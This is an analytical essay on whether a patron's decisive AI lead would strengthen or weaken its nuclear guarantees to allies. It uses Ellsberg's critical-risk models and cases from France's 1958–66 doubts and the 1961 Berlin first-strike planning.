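# The credibility of security guarantees to allies when the guarantor holds a decisive AI lead

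## What makes a promise to defend an ally believable

Extended deterrence is the threat of force, up to the use of nuclear weapons, to prevent an attack on another state. The state that makes the threat is the patron, and the state it protects is the ally. The United States has made such promises since the early 1950s and now makes them to more than thirty countries, mostly in Europe and Asia. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, gives three purposes for the policy: to show allies that Washington is committed to their security, to warn opponents that attacking an ally might bring a major American response, and to keep allies from wanting their own nuclear arsenals.

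A promise to defend an ally works only if other governments believe it. Its credibility is how likely they think the patron is to keep it. The ally and the adversary each judge this for themselves, and they may reach different conclusions.

A patron with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence might be able to destroy its adversaries' nuclear weapons before they could be launched, or shoot down those that were. Defending an ally would then be less dangerous, so the promise to do it might be easier to believe. But the patron might also have less need of its allies' bases or industry, and so less reason to fight for them. No state has ever held such a lead, so any knowledge of its effects has to come from theory and from past cases in which a patron's exposure to attack, or its interest in an ally, changed for some other reason.

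### Why the promise is hard to believe

Any deterrent threat requires the means and the will to carry it out. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington research group that favours a restrained foreign policy, adds that the adversary must expect not to be harmed if it holds back. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

In a 1959 monograph, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that the attack will fail because the defence is strong. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, even if the attack succeeds. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares the two on the factors an attacker would weigh. The defending forces are very likely to resist, but the damage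 they can do is limited and fairly easy to estimate. Nuclear retaliation would do enormously more damage but is much less likely, since whoever orders it invites the same in return. NATO's ground forces in Europe were weaker than the Soviet Union's for most of the Cold War, so the alliance relied on punishment, the less believable of the two.

Threats to punish are most convincing when a country makes them in its own defence. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling suggested, very tentatively, that threats on behalf of the homeland are credible even if unspoken, while a government has to work to make its threats about anywhere "abroad" persuasive. The difference comes from what each country has at stake. Van Hooft (2026) points out in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*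 that a war over an ally threatens the ally's existence, and probably the aggressor's, but threatens the guarantor's only if it chooses to take part. The United States, with an ocean between itself and almost everyone concerned, could stay out.

The United States had more reason to stay out of a war over Western Europe once joining one became dangerous. A second-strike force is a nuclear arsenal, or the part of one, that can survive an attack and retaliate. Two states that both have such forces are mutually vulnerable, meaning each can inflict catastrophic damage on the other even after a large attack on its own weapons. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that Soviet rockets would be able to reach American cities, so a promise to fight a nuclear war for Western Europe became a promise to put those cities at risk. *The Tangled Fates of Pittsburgh and Paris* (Pauly 2017) recounts that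 Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

Strategists call the underlying fear decoupling, the separation of the patron's security from the ally's, so that a war could ruin the ally and spare the patron. The patron may decline to use its nuclear weapons at all, which is abandonment, or it may use only short-range ones on and around the ally's territory, hoping the adversary will spare the patron's own cities. Snyder called the second nuclear entrapment, and for a West German in the 1960s it was hardly better than abandonment.

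Rühle, who spent more than thirty years on NATO's international staff, thinks de Gaulle's kind of question is a bad one. He thinks the answer to whether a president would trade one city for another will always be no, and should be. As he reads it, the promise means only that the United States will not rule out a nuclear response. Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press, two American scholars whom Rühle quotes and disagrees with, hold that fighting a major nuclear war for distant allies no longer makes sense for the United States, whoever is president. Rühle is surely right that a threat can have some force without being certain. But "not ruling out" covers everything from a negligible chance to a near certainty, and an ally will want to know roughly how likely a response is.

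### How much risk a patron will run

Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a March 1959 lecture published in 1968, analyzes the believability of threats with a two-player game. One player threatens to punish the other, the victim, for resisting. The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and if the victim resists, the threatener must choose whether to punish the defiance or accept it. Ellsberg observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has to guess how likely the punishment is.

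In a crisis over an ally, the adversary demands something at the ally's expense and war is the danger if the patron refuses, which puts the patron in the victim's place. Let *V* be what the patron loses by conceding, and *D* what it would lose in a nuclear war, measured on the same scale. If it concedes, it loses *V* for certain. If it stands firm, there is some probability *p* of war, and its expected loss is *p* × *D*. Standing firm is the better choice as long as *p* × *D* is smaller than *V*, or in other words as long as

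*p* < *V* / *D*.

The ratio *V*/*D* is the patron's critical risk, the highest chance of nuclear war it will accept before it backs down. Snyder and other scholars of crises later used the idea heavily.

Suppose that a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for the guarantor as losing the ally.

| Situation | *V* | *D* | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual vulnerability | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| AI reduces the damage the patron would suffer | 10 | 100 | 10% |
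| AI also reduces the ally's value to the patron | 1 | 100 | 1% |

In the second row, the patron will run ten times as much risk for its ally as before. In the third, it will run only as much risk as it did originally, although it is far safer. A lead in AI makes the patron more willing to run risks for its ally only if the lead cuts *D* by a larger proportion than *V*, and being stronger than the adversary does not guarantee that.

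In the model, a war can begin without anyone deciding to start it. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (*International Organization*, 2025) presents a model in which states may fight a conventional war over an asset while knowing that the fighting could escalate by accident into a nuclear exchange. This supports Rühle's case, because a president who would never order a nuclear attack for Estonia's sake might still send troops there and accept a small chance of a nuclear exchange by doing so.

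The steps American governments have taken to make their promises believable can each be read as an attempt to change one of these quantities. Van Hooft sorts them into three groups. The first is to station troops on allied soil. A small force serves as a tripwire because an attack on the ally would kill them, and a government that then backed down would be conceding much more than a distant country's territory. This raises *V*. The second is to develop military options between "surrender or suicide", such as strong conventional forces and short-range nuclear weapons, so that the patron can resist with a lower chance of all-out war at each step. The third, which strategists call damage limitation, is to lower *D* by reducing what an enemy could do to the United States, both by aiming at the enemy's missiles and command posts and by building missile defences.

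American experts disagree about whether damage limitation can work. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, describe the argument for it with the example of Estonia, which supporters say will believe an American nuclear promise only if Washington thinks it could survive the war that followed. Critics answer that no achievable arsenal would limit the damage by much in a war with Russia or China, because both would add weapons or hide them better. They also doubt that allies' worries have much to do with the size of the American arsenal. They think allies lack trust in the United States, and that more warheads will not supply it. In the terms of the model, the first school focuses on *D*, while the second thinks the problem is *V*. Acton and Panda do not take a side, because eighty years without nuclear use have left almost no evidence to settle the question.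 An AI lead large enough to make damage limitation work would answer the critics' objection about feasibility, but not their objection about trust.

The model is crude, and one of its important assumptions is that standing firm costs nothing if war does not come. In practice the patron moves forces, loses trade and spends money. If those costs come to *C*, and *D* includes them, the critical risk becomes (*V* − *C*) / (*D* − *C*). With *V* at 10, *D* at 100 and *C* at 2, it is about 8%, compared with 10% when *C* is zero. But if *V* is only 1, the crisis costs the patron more than the ally is worth to it, and it gives way at once even if the risk of war is zero. Reducing the damage from nuclear war would not help an ally in that position.

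This calculation also leaves out the ally's own losses, except to the extent that the patron cares about them. A patron that can accept a 10% chance of war because its own cities are fairly safe accepts the same risk for an ally that may have no such protection. An adversary would find this patron more frightening, but the ally might too, because it would now worry that its patron will be too bold instead of worrying that it will do nothing.

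The adversary also has a critical risk. Suppose it values the disputed territory at 30 and would lose 1,000 in a war, so it will accept a 3% risk of war. If the patron will accept only 1%, the adversary can let the danger grow until the patron gives way, but it should yield first if the patron will accept 10%. If the patron then came to value the ally a tenth as much, its critical risk would fall to 1% and the adversary would regain the advantage. The advantage here depends on the balance of interests, meaning how much each side cares about the dispute as distinct from how strong it is. This comparison assumes that each side knows the other's critical risk. Robert Powell, a political scientist, dropped that assumption in his 1988 paper *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, and found that the more resolute state may fail to prevail and that greater resolve can even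 make a state less likely to prevail. Critical risk is therefore a much better guide to what a patron would be willing to do than to how a crisis would end.

### The chance that the adversary strikes early

Besides making demands, the adversary might attack first because it fears that the patron is about to. Ellsberg examined this possibility in a second paper, *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), where he asked how strongly the Soviet Union would have to expect an American first strike before it preferred to launch its own.

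The answer depends on how the Soviet leaders rated three outcomes: no all-out war, a war in which they struck first, and a war in which they were second. Measure the losses in both kinds of war from the peaceful outcome. The Soviet Union would then be indifferent between waiting and striking when the probability of an American strike equalled

(loss if it strikes first) / (loss if it is struck first).

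Ellsberg also called this a critical risk, but it is a different quantity from *V*/*D*, so "strike threshold" is a clearer name. If a state would lose 90 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, the threshold is 90%, and the state will wait unless it is almost sure that an attack is coming. Suppose the patron then acquires the means for a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy all of the adversary's nuclear weapons before they are used. The adversary's loss from being struck first might rise to 300, because it would have no arsenal left and be at the patron's mercy. If it would still lose only 90 by striking first, the threshold falls to 30%, and an ambiguous warning that it would once have ignored could be enough to make it strike.

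Ellsberg's own example was an American proposal to station medium-range missiles with allies in Europe. The missiles would have been above ground, fixed in place and slow to fire. They would have greatly strengthened an American first strike but added little to retaliation, since the Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack. The Soviet threshold for striking first would therefore fall. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack, because they could see that the United States had more to gain by going first. Each change would make the other more dangerous. Ellsberg preferred missiles on submarines, bombers kept in the air and other forces that could survive an attack without making an American first strike more effective. The guarantor could also use an AI lead to make this kind of improvement. If that made retaliation more certain, it would make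 striking first more dangerous for the adversary and raise the threshold again.

In a footnote to the same paper, Ellsberg disagrees with Herman Kahn, a colleague at RAND, who had argued that a strong American first-strike capability would deter the Soviet Union from lesser provocations that might bring on such a strike. An attack on an ally is the obvious example. But the capability that supports the promise to the ally also gives the adversary a reason to strike first. Ellsberg had other objections to the policy, though his immediate point was that it conflicts with the aim of preventing an adversary's first strike.

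An early launch by the adversary can also undo the patron's gains. In the worked example, the damage the patron expects to suffer, *D*, fell from 1,000 to 100. If that reduction depends on destroying the adversary's missiles on the ground, it holds only when the patron shoots first, and an adversary that launches early can still do damage closer to 1,000. A shield that worked against a full attack would not have this weakness. Any forecast about AI and alliances therefore needs to account for the damage the patron expects to suffer, the value it puts on the ally, and the chance that the adversary strikes early.

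### Whom the promise has to convince

Denis Healey, the British defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, thought that allies were harder to convince than adversaries. In a formula that Pauly repeats, he said it takes only "five percent credibility of American retaliation" to deter the Russians, but ninety-five percent to reassure the Europeans.

The percentages are rhetorical, but simple arithmetic shows why the first could be so low. Yamashita gives a formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which an attack is unattractive when the probability of retaliation, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the probability of no retaliation, multiplied by the gain from the attack. At a 5% probability of retaliation, deterrence holds if the harm is more than nineteen times the gain, as it would be with nuclear retaliation for an attack on almost any piece of territory. The ally has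 no such gain to weigh and could lose its existence, so a 95% chance that nobody would come to its aid is a strong argument for building its own bomb.

*Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) argued that deterring adversaries had become harder than reassuring allies. It reported that allies were by then confident Washington would respond to an attack, while Russia, China and North Korea believed they cared more about their own neighbourhoods than the United States did and could make it back down. Van Hooft, writing ten years later, finds that allied doubts had grown over the decade. But Healey's formula also leaves out a problem that remains even when allies are confident. A Japanese participant in one of Santoro and Glosserman's discussions had no doubt that the United States would retaliate after a North Korean strike, but said, "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." An ally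 can be sure its patron will retaliate and still want a defence that stops the attack, which requires denial.

### What would count as a decisive lead

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in AI large enough to overturn the military balance between major powers. A country whose companies have the best models does not have such a lead until it has used them to build sensors, weapons or defences that change what a war would do to each side. It also has to do this before its rival catches up or finds a counter.

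No state has a decisive AI lead today. The United States is ahead of China in AI, but by too little to have altered the nuclear balance. Acton and Panda say Russia probably has a few hundred more warheads than the United States, and cite a Pentagon estimate that China had just over 600 in 2024, with hundreds of new silos under construction. They acknowledge that new technology could make American missile defences and strikes on enemy missiles more effective, but say it could also endanger America's own forces and, even more, their command systems. A lead would be decisive only if it let the United States escape mutual vulnerability, which critics of damage limitation believe is impossible.

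The three quantities could change before that point, and they need not change together. A patron could come to need an ally's factories less while its own cities remained just as exposed, which would lower *V* and leave *D* unchanged. The probabilities in Ellsberg's calculation are the adversary's own estimates, so if Moscow or Beijing came to believe that an American disarming strike was a year or two away, the pressure to act early would begin then, even if they were wrong.

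## France's doubts about American protection, 1958 to 1966

In the late 1950s the damage the United States could expect from a nuclear war (*D*) rose steeply, while its interest in Western Europe (*V*) stayed much the same. France reacted more strongly than any other ally. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, and in 1966 de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command. He told the Americans that their country's vulnerability to nuclear attack was one of his reasons, but he had several others, most of which had little to do with it.

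### De Gaulle and Kennedy in Paris

De Gaulle made his case at length on 1 June 1961, during Kennedy's visit to Paris. The heading of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) covers all three days of the visit, but Time's *The Presidency* places the NATO discussion on the second afternoon. De Gaulle began by distinguishing the alliance, which nobody questioned, from the military organisation that had grown up around it. The organisation dated from a time when the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons and the European powers were weak, so an American defence of Europe under American command had been "perfectly natural".

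Both conditions had since changed. De Gaulle said the two superpowers were "more or less equal" and each could destroy the other, so Washington would find it extremely difficult to decide to use nuclear weapons. He thought it would do so only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened, and he expected the same of the Soviet Union, and of France once it had nuclear weapons. The United States was well ahead in weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, but de Gaulle did not think the difference mattered. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) for the closing meeting on 2 June records his argument that "each can kill the other and either could kill Europe".

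Six weeks earlier his foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, had told the American ambassador, James Gavin, how he thought a war would go. According to Gavin's report, the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, Couve expected Soviet forces to drive the allies back through Germany and into France. The United States would fire tactical nuclear weapons, which he defined as those used outside both superpowers' territory, but would hold back its strategic ones because firing them would invite retaliation against American territory. Western Europe would be totally destroyed, and perhaps liberated afterwards. Snyder called this outcome nuclear entrapment.

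De Gaulle described the same war to Kennedy but was less sure that it would stay in Europe. He doubted that the distinction between tactical and strategic weapons was real, and thought the first use of nuclear weapons would probably escalate to all-out nuclear war. If he was right, the Americans could not escape a nuclear war in Europe, and the Soviet Union had good reason never to start one. Couve's view implied that such a war could devastate Europe alone. Even without knowing which man was right, a French government could dislike having its security depend on it.

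Kennedy replied that the defence of Europe and the defence of the United States were the same. If an enemy took over Europe's manpower and resources, he said, the United States would face certain defeat. He had troops in Europe so that an attack on the allies would be "physically and automatically" an attack on his own country. He also pointed to Korea, where the United States had intervened without hesitating. In making these arguments about *V*, Kennedy did not deny that *D* had risen.

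Kennedy argued that Italy, Turkey and Greece would never have nuclear weapons and would always depend on somebody's guarantee. His sharpest point was that if France offered one, the Germans could doubt it for the same reasons that the French doubted the American one. De Gaulle answered that "the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic", so France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than the United States did to France's. This is a reasonable argument, because an army that had crossed Germany would be on the French border. But it doesn't apply to Turkey or Greece, and even in the German case, a Soviet offer to spare France if it stayed out might have tempted a French president.

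De Gaulle was courteous about the American promise. He told Kennedy, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," and then asked how anyone could be certain. He wanted to know at what moment the United States would decide that the situation called for atomic weapons, and he thought that in Kennedy's place he would not know either. Kennedy could not answer this by assuring him of American good faith, because de Gaulle was not questioning it.

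The question about trading New York for Paris does not appear in the released text of this conversation, but censors have withheld several passages. Pauly quotes it from another 1961 State Department record, in which the speaker recalls that "the General himself had asked" it. The "we" in the same sentence suggests that the speaker was an American reminding de Gaulle or someone else of an earlier exchange. The most likely occasion is the presidents' talk about Berlin on 31 May, when de Gaulle was urging Kennedy to hold firm, but the date is uncertain.

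At the closing meeting Kennedy promised to consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, as Eisenhower had promised Britain. He made an exception for an attack so imminent that it threatened American survival. De Gaulle welcomed the promise, but although consultation might let France object to an American nuclear strike in Asia, it would not oblige a president to launch one in France's defence. De Gaulle told Kennedy as they parted that he now had more confidence in the United States, but he did not slow the French nuclear programme.

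### How a small force might deter a large one

Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general, supplied the theory behind France's nuclear force. Air & Space Forces Magazine explained his reasoning to American readers in about 1964. He argued that two nuclear powers would not attack each other because each would lose more in a war than it could win. A nuclear power could impose its will on a country without nuclear weapons unless another nuclear power intervened, but the penalty for intervening would be so severe that no aggressor would believe a promise to do it. Gallois concluded that every leading state needed its own nuclear weapons.

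He argued that a small force would be enough because it need only threaten more damage than the country is worth to an attacker. The Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry to be rid of the United States, but it would not accept such losses to conquer France. This idea is called proportional deterrence, and Alexander George's formula from the last section shows how it works. Suppose that the Soviet Union would gain 20 from conquering France, lose 1,000 from American retaliation and lose 100 from French retaliation.

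| Who retaliates | Cost to the attacker | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 | about 2% |
| France | 100 | about 17% |
| France, after losing nine-tenths of its force | 10 | about 67% |

Gallois was betting that Soviet leaders would put the chance of American retaliation close to zero and the chance of French retaliation far above 17%, since France would be fighting for its existence. The French planned to attack Moscow, Leningrad and other cities, because a force built on this logic did not need to hit missile silos. Their Mirage IV bombers would carry bombs of about sixty kilotons, several times the power of the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

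The last row of the table shows the main weakness. A few dozen bombers on known airfields are a tempting target, and proportional deterrence depends on how many would survive a surprise attack. A French president might also be unwilling to use them, because if he answered a conventional invasion by destroying Moscow, he could expect the Soviet Union to destroy France in return. Even so, his threat is easier to believe than an American threat to do the same for France's sake.

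Gallois thought that the Hungarian government could have forced Moscow to negotiate in November 1956 if it had been able to inflict "three 'Hiroshimas'" on the Soviet Union. This is a poor example because Soviet troops were already stationed in Hungary and would have tried to seize the bombs first. His general claim that no state will risk destruction for another also had implications France did not want. If it is true, a French guarantee to West Germany is worthless and the Germans need their own bomb. Couve told Kennedy in 1963 that France would never help them make one.

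The French force did not entirely replace the American guarantee. The magazine observed that an aggressor willing to absorb the French reprisal would still risk American intervention. Some of the force's deterrent value therefore came from the United States, which de Gaulle said he could not count on.

### Washington's alternatives

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted to be able to meet an attack at whatever level it came. NATO would resist with conventional forces first. If it had to use nuclear weapons, it would begin with military targets and spare Soviet cities, so that Moscow had a reason to spare American ones. This strategy, called flexible response, became NATO's official policy in 1967. It was supposed to make the American promise more believable by making it less dangerous to begin keeping it.

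De Gaulle, however, told Kennedy in their 1961 conversation that if the Americans were raising the threshold for nuclear use, they must have decided that in some cases they would not use nuclear weapons. Kennedy said that he only wanted better control, because some American companies and battalions had nuclear weapons and a local clash over Berlin might lead them to use the weapons. Stricter control makes an accidental nuclear war less likely, but it also leaves more time for a conventional war, which the Europeans would have to fight on their own soil.

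Flexible response required one authority to choose the targets, because a single French bomb on Moscow could bring Soviet missiles down on New York even if the Americans had carefully avoided cities. At Ann Arbor in June 1962, McNamara publicly called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and not credible as deterrents. The American columnist Walter Lippmann compared the alliance to a fast car on a mountain road, where only one person can steer. In a reply quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the French writer Raymond Aron said it was "expecting a lot" for Europeans to have complete faith in the driver when they could not be sure of his intentions.

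Britain's experience gave some reason to take Aron's question seriously. The British had planned to keep their bombers useful with Skybolt, an American missile that aircraft could fire from a distance, but the United States cancelled it late in 1962. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan brought a protest from more than a hundred of his own members of parliament to his meeting with Kennedy at Nassau that December. Kennedy offered him Polaris submarine missiles instead, which Britain would assign to NATO but could use independently if its supreme national interests were at stake. The Americans made France a similar offer, although France had neither the submarines nor the warheads for Polaris. De Gaulle turned it down in January 1963, at the press conference where he also rejected British entry into the Common Market.

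Washington's next message to the allies was less generous. *U.S. Will Not Try To Punish De Gaulle*, an Associated Press report carried by the New Zealand Press Association in February, said American officials were quietly warning European governments that letting de Gaulle take the lead might force a reappraisal of the American role in Europe's defence. The warning may have made the other allies more careful, but it also confirmed that American protection had political conditions. That made it poorly suited to discouraging de Gaulle, who already complained that the Americans might not stay.

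The United States proposed the Multilateral Force for allies without nuclear weapons, above all West Germany. It would have been a fleet of surface ships with Polaris missiles and multinational crews. Paul Stehlin, a former chief of the French air force, objected that requiring every member's consent to fire would probably paralyse the fleet. The proposal did not address the allies' fear that the United States would fail to fire, because a share in the fleet would have given them another way to stop a launch but no way to order one.

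Couve raised a different objection with Kennedy in May 1963. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1963) records his fear that the fleet would become an essentially American and German project and make the Germans want a larger nuclear role. Kennedy thought the French bomb tempted the Germans far more. Couve admitted that France might be setting a bad example, but asked where Germany would find uranium or a testing site. Kennedy pointed out that Israel had managed to get uranium. Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy that November, stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and it was never built.

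NATO settled for a more modest arrangement, the Nuclear Planning Group. From December 1966 it brought defence ministers from non-nuclear countries into discussions of how and when the alliance might use nuclear weapons, while the president kept the decision to use American ones. Kennedy had seen the need in 1961, when he told de Gaulle that countries such as Turkey and Germany should not feel they had no voice in their own security. The group did nothing to protect American cities, so *D* did not change. West Germany still accepted the arrangement and did not build a bomb.

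France stayed out of the group. In March 1966 de Gaulle had told Johnson that France would withdraw from the integrated command and that allied headquarters and troops would have to leave the country, though he kept France in the alliance. Leaving the command was less risky for him than it would have been for a German chancellor, because the American troops in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army whether or not French officers served under an American commander.

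### Other reasons for a French bomb

The dates fit poorly with the explanation that de Gaulle's argument to Kennedy suggests, that France built a bomb because the vulnerability of American cities had made the guarantee doubtful. France set up its atomic energy commission in 1945 and began a military programme in 1955, but by Gallois's own account, American territory came under direct nuclear threat only with the Soviet long-range missile of 1957. Designers conceived the Mirage IV bomber that same year, and in April 1958, shortly before de Gaulle took office, the government set 1960 as the date of the first test. French officials in 1955 could see that long-range missiles were coming. If this prompted the programme, they were acting on a forecast, at a time when the guarantee was about as safe to give as it had ever been.

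In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France, in league with Israel, invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the invasion and put pressure on the pound until Britain gave up, and France had to stop as well. Soviet leaders meanwhile hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. Guy Mollet's government, which had been hesitant about a bomb, supported the military nuclear programme more firmly afterwards. The United States abandoned the French at Suez because it disagreed with them about what was worth fighting for, not because it feared an attack on New York, so a guarantor whose own cities were safe could have done the same.

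France also wanted higher standing in the alliance. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, believed that de Gaulle's central aim was a directorate of the United States, Britain and France. In the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting*, Rusk tells Kennedy that neither de Gaulle nor Couve had ever asked for nuclear help. De Gaulle had proposed a three-power arrangement to Eisenhower and Macmillan in September 1958. He raised it again with Kennedy at their closing meeting in 1961, when he suggested a small standing group to plan the use of Western nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. The day before, he had said that the smaller allies "count for very little". His interest in planning for places such as Cuba suggests that the safety of Paris was not his only concern.

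De Gaulle also had domestic reasons. In April 1961 a group of French generals in Algeria rebelled against the government. De Gaulle told Kennedy that officers under international command had lost the habit of answering to their own state, though he did not blame NATO for the revolt. He thought the French would not obey a government unless they felt it was responsible for defending them.

By 1963 French officials could make the case for the bomb without questioning the American promise. Kennedy told Couve that the danger of a Soviet attack on Europe was now minimal. According to the National Security Archive record, Couve agreed that French and American interests were essentially the same and said that Europe would always need American support. He said France needed nuclear weapons because it was a different country and had to look to its own future, as the British did.

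Doubt about the American guarantee was common in Europe, so it does not by itself explain why France built a bomb. West Germany was more exposed than France and would have been the first battlefield in Couve's war, and Italy, Turkey and Greece depended on the same president. Yet, as Pauly notes, most American allies built no bomb. Some could not have done so, and in 1954 West Germany had renounced the right to make nuclear weapons. France was unusual in having both the means and the ambition. It had the scientists, a desert to test in and no treaty in its way, and its leaders thought that a great power ought to have the bomb.

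De Gaulle's later remarks fit awkwardly with his earlier doubts. In 1969 Richard Nixon asked him whether the Russians found the American deterrent credible. De Gaulle answered, in an account published by the Nixon Foundation (2014), that the Russians knew the United States could not let them conquer Europe, because they would then take Africa too and leave the Americans cut off on their own side of the Atlantic. The Russians might have some early success with tactical weapons, he said, but the Americans would eventually have to use all their power. Kennedy had told him much the same in 1961, when de Gaulle was "by no means certain" that the Soviets believed it. De Gaulle may have changed his mind, or found it easier to be generous once he had his own bomb and was working for better relations with Moscow. He may also have thought, as Healey did, that the Russians needed less convincing than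 the Europeans.

Ambition and Suez seem to have mattered more than American vulnerability in starting the French nuclear programme. That vulnerability then gave de Gaulle an argument that Washington could not refute, and probably strengthened his wish to keep French forces free of American control.

### If the United States had become invulnerable again

If the United States had found a way to make its own territory safe in 1961, de Gaulle could no longer have said that it would hesitate for fear of destruction, and he would have had little reason to ask whether it would trade New York for Paris. This would have mattered because he had called the old arrangement natural while the American nuclear monopoly lasted, and Gallois thought the West could hold its position in Europe as long as American territory stayed out of Soviet reach.

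Gallois also looked at the years from 1945 to 1953, when the United States had first a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. According to a summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he complained that moral constraint, timidity and "even real terror" had kept the Americans from exploiting it, while the West lost its control or influence over nearly a billion people. Soviet leaders had realised that Washington would resort to nuclear weapons only for absolutely vital objectives. Gallois gave too little weight to how few bombs the United States had at first, and to its good reasons for not threatening to use them. Even so, an ally that was less than vital to the United States could not have taken much comfort from America's own safety alone.

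If the United States had been invulnerable, Couve would have had more reason to fear a war that destroyed Europe and spared the two superpowers, because the United States was certain to be spared. De Gaulle had remarked that each superpower could kill the other and either could kill Europe, and only the first part would have stopped being true. Whether Europe gained would have depended on how the Americans had made themselves safe. If they could destroy Soviet weapons of every range before launch, Paris would have been safer too. If they had a shield over North America but none over France, American security would have been completely separate from European security, and the Soviet Union could still have held Paris hostage.

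France would also have remained dependent on the United States. De Gaulle told the French that a country without its own deterrent would entrust its defence, its existence and "in the end" its policy to a foreign and uncertain protectorate. American invulnerability would have made that protection less uncertain, but it would still have been foreign. The French had also told Kennedy in 1961 that they would not fight in Laos, and de Gaulle foresaw crises in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A United States safe from attack at home might have entered more of those crises, with less reason to consult Paris first.

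Kennedy's best argument might also have been weaker. He had said that the United States would fight for Europe because it could not let an enemy have Europe's people and industry, and de Gaulle's answer to Nixon rested on the same idea. Being alone on the American continent would frighten the United States less if no enemy could attack it there. Losing Europe would then be easier to bear, and *V* might have fallen along with *D*.

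## The Berlin and Cuban crises: what American nuclear superiority was worth

The crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 are the closest precedent for a guarantor that might be able to disarm its adversary. By late September 1961, American intelligence agencies had concluded that very few Soviet missiles could reach the United States, and a White House adviser had sketched a plan to destroy the Soviet long-range force on the ground. In June, de Gaulle had told Kennedy that the two superpowers were more or less equal, and most governments would have agreed. Kennedy never attempted such a strike, and scholars still disagree about whether the American advantage helped him.

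### The balance in September 1961

In June the agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles, though a State Department record shows that they doubted the figure before autumn. On 21 September they cut it to between 10 and 25. Their new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), drew on new evidence about Soviet test ranges and launch sites, but the agencies claimed good coverage of only slightly more than half the areas where missiles were likely to be. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he thought there were about 50, enough to seriously threaten American bombers and missiles at their bases.

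The advantage was also temporary, and a president who wanted to exploit Soviet weakness had perhaps two years to do so. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 launchers by the middle of 1963. A later estimate in the State Department records put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963, with about twenty of them in hardened silos.

Western Europe was much more exposed than the United States. The Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could hit NATO countries from Norway to Turkey. Washington could now truthfully tell its allies that it was far stronger than the Soviet Union, but they would have been in almost as much danger as before.

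### A plan to strike first

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, feared that a defeat on the ground near Berlin would leave Kennedy with one terrible option. Kaysen (1961) explained in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* that the existing war plan, SIOP-62, would send 2,258 bombers and missiles carrying 3,423 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. It would kill 54% of the Soviet population, more than 100 million people, in the first three days alone. An attack that large would alert the Soviet Union, which would almost certainly retaliate against American and European cities. Kaysen questioned whether this was a sensible response to the defeat of three divisions at the East German border, and whether the president would be ready to order it.

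Kaysen thought a much smaller attack might be possible. He counted 88 points to hit: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases from which they could fly on to the United States, and 16 aiming points at missile sites. The home bases and missile sites had to be hit first. Some were close together, so 41 bombers could cover all 62 within about fifteen minutes. He assumed a quarter of the aircraft would be lost on the way, so 55 would be sent. They would cross the Soviet border at many points and fly low to avoid radar. Other aircraft would strike the remaining bases about an hour later, while the rest of the American force stayed in reserve to discourage the Soviet Union from firing its remaining weapons.

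| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming points | 1,077 | 88 |
| Soviet deaths | more than 100 million | 500,000 to 1 million in the initial raid |
| American deaths | at least 16 million | from none to many millions |

The difficulty was the range in the last cell. Kaysen admitted that there might be more missile sites than he had counted, and that some Soviet bombers might be in the air and missile submarines at sea. Anything from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could get through. "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill," he wrote. If only a few of the Soviet Union's 1,000 to 2,000 megatons fell on American cities, between 5 million and 13 million people would die, because a small number of large bombs could wipe out New York and Chicago.

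This plan gave allied cities lower priority. Kaysen left the destruction of the missiles aimed at Europe to later attacks, or hoped that the threat to Soviet cities would keep Moscow from firing them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lyman Lemnitzer, soon told Kennedy that alert Soviet crews with fuelled missiles could launch in five to ten minutes. Unless the crews near the western border were on routine standby, they could have fired on London or Bonn before any American aircraft reached them. Kaysen's strike might have reduced the damage to the United States (*D*) while provoking an attack on the allies the president would have gone to war to defend.

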